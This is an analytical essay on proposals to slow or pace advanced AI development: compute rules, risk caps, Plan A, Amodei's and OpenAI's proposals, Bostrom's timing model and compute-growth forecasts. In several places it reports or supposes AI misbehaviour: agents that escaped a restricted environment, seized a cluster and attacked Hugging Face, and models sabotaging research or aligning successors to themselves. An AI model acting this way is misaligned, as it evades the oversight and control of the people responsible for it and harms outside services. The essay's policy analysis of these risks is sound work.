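Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for (coding uplift − 1) gives a rough idea of the effect. Over nine months, that quantity grows by a factor of 2^(9/5), or about 3.5. If the newest models give an uplift of 2, as he thinks they do now, nine-month-old models give about 1.3. If the newest give 20, the older ones give about 6.5. The rule would therefore slow coding by about a third today and two thirds when the Automated Coder arrives. Coding is only part of research, so overall progress would slow by less.

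This pattern is better than the one fixed shares produce, because the restriction tightens as progress speeds up. The rule may also be easier to agree on, because people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate AI research should expect it to burden them little. It also gives outsiders time to examine a new model before that model has a chance to sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

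To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Many cases would be unclear, such as when an engineer asks a new model to fix a program that both a product team and a research team use. Exceptions for safety research and testing would create more unclear cases, and companies would have an incentive to exploit them. The group thinks auditors could learn to make these judgments with practice, but recommends dropping the exceptions if they prove too complicated. It advises the government to choose either this rule or the compute shares, though a published safety share could accompany this rule.

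The AI Futures Project would prefer a system that limits risk directly, if governments could run it well. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. Companies that couldn't satisfy the assessors would have to slow down or work more safely.

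The advantage of a risk cap is that a company could develop AI faster by being more careful. It might choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or pay for more monitoring. If it caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, the right response would be to take that model out of use, and a risk cap would reward the company for doing so, while a rule about compute would not.

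The figure of 1 per cent comes from an example. In it, the assessors believe that takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a risk of 1 per cent a month for 18 months, the total is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42,

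which is close to the target. But the cap is meant to make takeoff longer. If three companies stay at the limit for 30 months, the exponent becomes 90 and the total risk rises to about 60 per cent. The table gives the total for other limits and durations, treating the risk in each month as separate.

| Monthly limit for each of three companies | 18 months | 30 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
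| 1 per cent | 42% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.5 per cent | 24% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.1 per cent | 5% | 9% | 16% |

A monthly cap therefore does not limit total risk unless something also limits the number of months and companies. Regulators could instead set a limit on total risk and divide it among companies and months. To keep the total at 40 per cent over 30 months, for example, they would need to lower the monthly limit to about 0.57 per cent. The group calls its example limit enormously high, and contrasts it with the US aviation standard of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

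Engineers can base estimates of aviation risk on tests and accident records, but there is no record of AI takeovers. Assessors would have to rely on judgement, and the difference between 0.5 and 1 per cent might reflect little more than who made the estimate. Companies would press them for lower numbers, and a hostile government could press for higher ones to punish a company it disliked. Neither would have much to dispute in a rule that reserves 70 per cent of compute for customers. A monthly assessment might also give companies little reason to invest in safety research that takes years to produce results. The risk cap is the best of the four options in principle, but it depends the most on institutions that don't exist yet.

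The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time of the Automated Coder, but its members disagree about starting now. Some think it would clearly help. Others consider it neutral or only slightly good, because an early start mostly lengthens the time before the Automated Coder and does less to lengthen the takeoff. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind or fail to notice that the moment has come. They all favour trying a moderate version immediately. They also accept that a purely American slowdown could gain only about a year before China caught up, so they hope it would lead to an international one.

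### Plan A

The same group, the AI Futures Project, had already described an international slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The group presents this year-by-year scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI releases convinces the US government that it has lost control of events, so it proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees because it has similar fears and because, as it is losing the AI race, it would gain from an enforced tie. The two countries move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect.

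Development restarts in the early 2030s, with existing companies training better models under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the countries pause development again, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted people. Millions or billions of copies then work on alignment and many other problems inside heavily guarded data centres. The network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. By 2040 the researchers are confident they have aligned these AIs. The governments give the AIs control over a few critical things, such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Development resumes towards superintelligence.

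The pause comes at this level because of the argument about the value of time. Models near human level may be similar enough to current ones for familiar safety methods to mostly work, and safeguards may contain them if those methods fail. Superintelligence would defeat both precautions. The plan therefore pauses at the most useful AI that people can still hope to control, and uses it to prepare for more capable AI.

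Alexander also explains why the planners don't go as slowly as possible. Treaties break down. New START, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after the two countries fell out over Ukraine. A country might hide some of its chips, and the planners calculate that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of existing compute could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Better methods might eventually let a university-sized computer train a dangerous AI. Meanwhile the world remains exposed to dangers that aligned AI might reduce, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Each of these is a reason to finish within a few decades. Alexander treats 2040 as partly a storytelling device, and says that if the AIs later asked for until 2100 to make sure of superintelligence, people should agree.

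These are good reasons not to rely on an agreement lasting fifty years, but they apply to Plan A as well. If Plan A collapsed in 2036, both countries would have far more capable AI than they started with, and many chips to improve it with. If a halt collapsed at the same time, they would resume development from less capable AI. Plan A is the better bet only if the AI it produces does enough useful safety work before anything goes wrong.

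The scenario can't settle that. It assumes by design that the United States makes only good decisions, although other countries behave realistically. It is therefore useful for finding out what a successful slowdown would involve, but much less so for judging how likely one is.

One reader of the group's announcement shared the MIRI team's worry that researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He thought Plan A increases this risk by requiring AI research to be open to the public, and he would restrict publication and teaching much as the MIRI draft would. Another reader replied that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute, but gave no evidence for the figure.

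Plan A includes measures to slow progress in methods, and one of its authors was willing to consider stricter ones if governments were. But he worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter pointed out that if inspectors from both governments discovered a very efficient method and kept it from everyone else, each government could use it without the other knowing. Publishing the method would be dangerous too. Neither side in this exchange had a way to make an agreement survive such a discovery, so Plan A depends on nobody making one before alignment is ready.

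A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, would put more weight on restricting the supply of compute and less on suppressing new methods. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Another critic preferred Plan S, the scenario's outline of a much longer delay, and wanted to spend the time on making people more intelligent. An author replied that enhancing most of the population was very unlikely within 60 years, but conceded that Plan S was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A, the scenario's preferred pace, which ends in 2040.

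Another reason openness is central to the plan is that AI companies are hard to assess without it. A METR staff member writes in Planned Obsolescence that assessors had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific danger, so they couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. A friend compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. If everyone could see all AI research, outside scientists could find problems that nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies could report one another's violations.

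The same writer admits that total transparency would nearly wipe out some extremely valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead, and expects that governments will have to settle for a more limited system of auditors. In the scenario, the two countries can look at each other's research and discuss whatever worries them. Under the more limited system, they would have to write detailed rules in advance for a technology they don't yet understand, so Plan A would lose some of its appeal.

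### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay was the first detailed case for pacing from the head of a leading AI company. He gives two reasons for writing it. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

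He proposes three steps. First, companies should give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, to check whether the companies keep their safety promises. He immediately committed Anthropic to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wants companies to set standards voluntarily while governments draft laws, and he would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

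The steps Amodei lists don't specify how much to slow down. "Adequate time" to align a model could mean two weeks or two years. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote. A rule that slows every company equally may suit the one in front. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to write the details.

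On 30 November, in an essay that goes some way towards answering both complaints, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the content of its five principles:

1. Companies must assess risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
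2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models. The authorities can block a model's training, internal use or release if it poses an unacceptable risk to society.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
4. After a large gain in capability, a company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator can extend the wait.
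5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet safety and security standards for that level, and the authorities can stop their training or deployment if they don't.

The waiting period is a shorter version of the nine-month rule. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version on itself. If capability rises smoothly, the calculation above for nine-month-old models gives a rough comparison.

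| Wait before a model can do AI research | Coding uplift when the newest models give 2 | Coding uplift when the newest models give 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 18.8 |
| 60 days | 1.8 | 15.5 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 6.5 |

On these figures, Anthropic's trial would hardly slow research, and even a 90-day wait would leave about two thirds of the uplift in place. The wait is also meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Ninety days might be enough to discover a problem but probably not to solve a hard one, so there much depends on how readily the regulator would use its power to extend the wait.

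The second and fifth principles could be stronger. A regulator that can refuse permission to train could impose a long delay, or even a halt. But someone must first decide which risks are unacceptable and which standards go with which capabilities, and the law would be only as strict as those decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. He thinks a company could easily satisfy the letter of such a law, and he asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He also reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators quite the access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. The METR writer's experience suggests how awkward protecting those secrets can be. During an early exercise inside a company, one METR employee spent three weeks hiding from his own manager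 what he had learned.

Amodei still rejects a pause. He says it is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason is an objection to a pause by one side, but a weak objection to one that both sides observe. The second is a reason to keep a pause short. As for the third, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible or how he would find out that he was wrong. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that critics who want a ban think the proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

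### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Most safety proposals address AI with bad goals, but Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded human understanding, so solving alignment alone would not make unlimited capability acceptable. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and they invite other developers to say the same.

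Under OpenAI's proposal, the limit should rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, and a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

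To locate the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is continuous and because the first stage of training directly improves prediction, so a developer can follow it during a training run.

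Perplexity is a poor basis for an enforceable limit, though. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki himself accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but they come from internal code that outsiders can't check. A company could also hold perplexity constant while making its models much more capable by training them to reason for longer. And because the measure compares one model's predictions with another's, it doesn't show how far a model surpasses people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit.

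OpenAI's plan leaves open where the first threshold should lie, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen to one that didn't. It also gives governments no specific role. Amodei welcomed the idea of a common measure, but he wants the law to decide when a company may proceed, while OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among the companies. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Until someone supplies those details, nobody can calculate how much delay the plan would produce. It would produce none if companies set the first threshold above anything they expected to build in the next few years.

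## The case against postponing advanced AI

The most direct objection to delaying advanced AI is that people would die waiting for it. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, mostly from disease and old age. If superintelligence could cure those conditions, even a short delay would mean a great many preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much delay is justified despite those deaths. He is an unexpected critic of long delays, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped persuade many people that advanced AI is dangerous.

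### The cost in lives

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for severe heart disease, whereas some writers compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill him. He might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and measures those interests by how long and how well they live. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

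(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97 per cent. This startling figure depends heavily on the assumption that AI would stop ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's main model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the launch comes after t years, people can expect to live for another

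E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term is the time they live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The launch date that maximises the total is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or today if this is negative.

Suppose that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Then r = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) is about 5.37. If the risk today is 50 per cent, the best wait is

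ln(0.5 × 5.37)/0.105 ≈ 9.4 years.

At a starting risk of 20 per cent the best wait is only eight months, and at 5 per cent it is zero. Whatever the starting risk, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to 1/5.37, or about 18.6 per cent. Another year of research would then cut the risk to 16.8 per cent, raising the chance of a good outcome by about 2.3 per cent in relative terms, but about 2.5 per cent of the people now alive would die during that year.

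Many people would be appalled at launching an AI with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. Bostrom therefore adds refinements to his model, some of which make its results more cautious. The table keeps safety progress at 10 per cent a year and adds one refinement at a time.

| Model | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
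| Future years discounted at 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People also averse to gambling with their lives | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because most of the benefit is centuries away. If life after launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can instead shorten the wait, since people want the better life sooner.

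The rate of safety progress matters more than any of these refinements. In the basic model with a risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is 1.7 years if research removes 90 per cent of the remaining risk each year, and 3.9 years if it removes half. If research removes only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once, because too many people would die before waiting made much difference. But with a 3 per cent discount rate, the best wait in that last case is 29 years. When safety research is slow, the model is therefore of little use unless people agree on how much the distant future matters.

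The best launch date also depends on how long people would live without AI. With a risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live, and nearly 13 years for someone with sixty. The old and the sick therefore have reason to want AI sooner than the young. Bostrom adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and often less time to wait. The best wait is longer if AI would extend life by less, rising from 9.4 years to 19.5 if AI would raise average life expectancy only from 40 years to 60.

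### The pause that Bostrom favours

Bostrom favours a pause, but only after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers would have the actual system to test and could use it to help them.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and a starting risk of 50 per cent falls by 5 per cent a year to about 39 per cent. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for nearly four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends with the risk at about 20 per cent. If people could also choose how fast to develop AGI, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch five years earlier, but at a higher risk of about 26 per cent.

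This plan assumes that the danger comes from launching AGI and that developers can study it safely beforehand. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, notes that the OpenAI models behind the July attack on Hugging Face were unreleased. They broke out of a restricted environment, took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters and attacked outside services. Bostrom acknowledges that his model simplifies by using a single launch date, but if building and testing AGI is itself dangerous, hurrying towards it is riskier than in his model.

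### What happens if future people count

A heart patient risks only his own life, whereas a failed launch would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Including those people changes the answer a great deal. If the aim is for humanity to have a long future, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting in the same way, because new generations replace the old. The main cost is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity first. Suppose that this chance is 0.1 per cent a year and that safety progress is again 10 per cent a year. To maximise the chance of reaching a good future, people should wait until the risk from AI falls to

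0.001/(0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that takes about 38 years. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best from this point of view if they make extinction less likely. He leaves the full analysis for later.

Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pressed Bostrom on this choice. One argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out. Another said that people also care about their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that people care about their ageing parents as well, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated morality. He said he would not argue that the view he had analysed was correct, or that it was the one he would endorse overall. Olle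 Haggstrom, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician who fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, still reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even for people alive today, AI may not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom accepts that if effective treatments for ageing were on their way without AGI, a delay of 50 years could make sense, because most people would survive it. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are.

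The model establishes that some people would die because of a delay, and that people who care mainly about those now living should not wait for AI to become almost perfectly safe. It does not show that AI should arrive sooner than it otherwise would, because that depends on the present risk and the rate of safety progress, and nobody has reliably measured either.

### The powers needed to enforce a delay

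Someone who rejects Bostrom's arithmetic may still fear the powers governments would need to enforce a delay, such as the MIRI draft's controls on chips and research. Bostrom warns that a strong control apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism. A short moratorium might also become permanent, because a global ban that worked would leave nowhere for AI development to continue. Bostrom suggests this could happen without anyone intending it if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, and so always had reason to wait a few more decades.

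Weaker enforcement has its own dangers. Development might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. If a national moratorium exempted the armed forces, AI work could move from companies to the military, where the public would know less about it and officials might use it to seize power.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give a recent example of how governments can misuse strong powers. They write that the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. A government might need the same powers in a real AI emergency, they add, but because of the danger of misuse they do not recommend expanding emergency powers.

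The MIRI team replies that unrestrained superintelligence would concentrate power even more. A government that inspects data centres still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, while a government or company with an obedient superintelligence might not. IFP describes an early version of the problem, in which a company automates its research and keeps for itself models far more advanced than any the public can use. That could give it great economic power, or an advantage in cyberattacks and persuasion.

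This reply is strong if superintelligence is near and its owners can control it. If superintelligence is far off, governments would be taking on dangerous powers to prevent something that wasn't imminent. A halt might also just delay the concentration of power. The MIRI team wants the halt to end with a single, internationally monitored AI project, and whoever controlled that project would have enormous power if it succeeded.

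How much freedom people would lose depends on the policy. Enforcing limits on how companies divide their computing power requires inspecting a few large firms. A halt lasting decades would also need something like the MIRI draft's research ban. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long halt than against a brief slowdown.

A leading company using its lead to take extra precautions would carry the fewest of these risks among the pauses Bostrom considers. This needs no new state powers, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that present leads are only a few months. He also sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

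Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Regulators might demand paperwork that slowed useful products without making anything safer. A recession could make countries more hostile to one another, and a compute overhang could make progress faster when the pause ended. Failed campaigns for a pause might discredit their supporters, although he allows that they might win more money for safety research. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but he gives no probabilities, so they cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good.

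### Whether there is any need to delay

If transformative AI is decades away, there is little reason to accept these drawbacks now. The best-known argument that society has plenty of time is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Companies must first turn better AI methods into useful products, and people and institutions must then learn to use those products and reorganise their work. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather help society withstand accidents and misuse than restrict the development of AI.

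Part of this view concerns how fast AI is improving, and the evidence from 2026 makes a long wait look less likely. IFP reports that, over the long run, the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 per cent. This isn't strong evidence by itself, because the company was testing its own product against only two people. In a simple METR forecast, AI can do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

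It is less clear that automation is making AI improve faster overall. According to IFP, Anthropic's figures show its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, but as of August the independent research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration. IFP also thinks full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. AI improves most easily in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and those gains may not carry over to messier work. The evidence makes it hard to be confident that AI able to do most AI research is decades away, but it does not show that capabilities will then grow explosively.

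These results are weaker evidence against the claim that AI will spread slowly through society, because none of them measures how quickly a hospital or a court can change the way it works. But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come with adoption. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before anyone had adopted them. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research long before most other organisations have used it.

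This view is also hard to combine with Bostrom's argument about lives. If AI improves health only gradually, there is less to gain from getting it early, and in his model a smaller gain in life expectancy justifies a longer wait.

IFP suggests that people with different forecasts of AI progress could agree on rules that apply only after AI passes a high threshold. Such rules would be very little burden if AI never reached the threshold, whereas a low limit on training compute would burden companies immediately, whether or not dangerous AI was near.

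### Building the capacity to act first

Winter and Bullock think there is a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, but they still oppose slowing it now. They argue that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, and that governments have a poor record of regulating technologies they don't yet understand. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied only to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

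Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for advanced AI instead of postponing it. AI companies would report safety information, and the law would protect employees who reported dangers. Governments would test new models, help companies protect them from theft, and hire more AI experts than current rules require, perhaps with a reserve of specialists for emergencies. They say the burden on companies would be tiny. An earlier American proposal would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The main cost would be public money. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of it, and would accept a 95 per cent chance of wasting it, because so much is at stake.

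Officials with new capabilities may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit this and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They point out that most of their measures give officials information and staff rather than power over companies. Supporters of a treaty could accept nearly all of these measures, since a treaty would also need officials who understood AI.

IFP goes further towards pacing. In August 2026 it assessed the open letter from AI company employees and concluded that the risks of automated AI research were uncertain but serious enough to justify preparation. It proposes that experts identify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to customer products or safety work. Under this proposal, AI could still improve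 much faster than it does today.

To prepare for this, IFP recommends 23 measures, which it chose partly because they would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and a data centre built to let outsiders verify what its computers are doing. American and Chinese officials would also work together on guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. None of the 23 is meant to slow American AI now, and some could speed it up by providing more electricity for AI and making data centres easier to build.

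But preparation takes time. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that if governments start building capacity only when the dangers are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response. Advocates of a halt can make the same argument against waiting to restrict AI. Once officials noticed a danger, they would still have to agree on a rule, pass it and enforce it. Winter and Bullock note that in 2023 the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. On Kokotajlo's median estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive only about 21 months after August 2026. If officials first noticed a danger that month and took two years to start enforcing a law, the law would take effect after the milestone it was meant to delay.

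Governments could save some of that time by passing a conditional rule now. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, and a slowdown could work this way without a new vote during a crisis. But to choose the event, legislators would have to say in advance what dangerous AI research looks like. Winter and Bullock, who think governments make this kind of prediction badly, would let an agency update such definitions as AI changed. That would keep the rule from going out of date, but companies close to the threshold would have a strong incentive to press the agency to raise it.

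## How far limits on computing power would delay advanced AI

Most plans for delaying AI restrict compute, because chips and data centres are much easier to locate than ideas. The first condition is that a policy restrain every input to progress. A limit on compute meets this condition only if finding better methods also takes more and more compute.

### Why slower compute growth could slow everything

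*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the more hopeful case for a limit. It measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at a 50 per cent success rate doubled every seven months, and the paper argues that growing compute drove this increase.

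Let C be the compute used to train a model and A the efficiency of the methods. The horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C. Since Y and compute both grew at steady rates, the relationship must be a power law:

Y = constant × (A × C)^γ.

Researchers improve A by running experiments, which take compute of their own, E. More experiments bring faster progress, but ideas get harder to find as methods improve:

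growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β.

For A to grow steadily, A^β has to rise as fast as E^λ, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If C and E both grow at a rate g, the horizon therefore grows at the rate

γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Halving g, the growth rate of compute, halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if compute quadruples in a year, methods become 4^0.95 ≈ 3.7 times as efficient, effective compute rises about 15-fold, and the horizon grows by a factor of about 15^0.454 ≈ 3.4. The horizon then doubles every 6.8 months, close to the observed seven months. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

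Horizons have recently grown faster than this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) finds a rate of progress that corresponds to a doubling every four to five months. Suppose that the best models can do 16-hour tasks and the milestone is a month of work, or 167 hours. Reaching it takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at four months each. If compute growth halved today, reaching it would take 27 months, a delay of a little over a year.

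### How good the evidence for this model is

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used much the same methods for models of several sizes, so differences in horizon within a family should come from training compute alone. The model predicts that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The largest models did somewhat worse than predicted, perhaps because Meta trained its big and small models on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9 per cent.

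This is a good fit, but it comes from only 30 data points, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. It also tests only the link from training compute to capability, and not the claim that matters most for a policy of delay, which is that better methods depend on experimental compute. The paper assumes that experiments, not researchers, are the bottleneck. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If their number keeps growing as before, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Adding AI researchers could make a large difference, but the paper assumes they cannot speed up progress without more compute.

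Recent history also fits the model imperfectly. Ho and colleagues find that frontier AI capability began to improve about twice as fast in April 2024. If the model held strictly, compute would also have had to start growing twice as fast. The acceleration may not be real, because their method also detected one in 38 per cent of simulations that contained none. But a new technique, training AI systems to reason at length before they answer, plausibly accounts for some of the gain.

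Under spending plans reported in September 2025, OpenAI's compute would grow at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If the paper's model is right, AI on that path would complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the work towards them falls in the period of slower growth. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, and there are hints of this in the results for the largest models, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years in the main forecast to seven.

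These dates are based on the older seven-month trend and on a spending plan that is now more than a year old. The slowdown comes from OpenAI's own budget, so it belongs in the baseline, and a law that held OpenAI to that plan would cause no further delay.

### How much better methods add on their own

Ho and colleagues' work can be used to estimate how fast AI would improve if training runs stopped growing while other progress continued. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, on which the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. They then used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much of that improvement comes from extra compute, and attributed the rest to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. With training compute fixed, capability would still rise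 by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the usual rate.

By their own conversion, the time horizon would then double every seven and a half months instead of every four. Fixed-compute progress could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which means a doubling time from nearly two years down to four and a half months. The central figure agrees well with the estimates of Whitfill and colleagues, in which methods account for 49 per cent (0.95/1.95) of progress.

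A limit on all of a company's compute would do much more, if experiments really are the bottleneck. With E frozen, the equation for A gives

A after t years ÷ A today = (1 + βgt)^(1/β),

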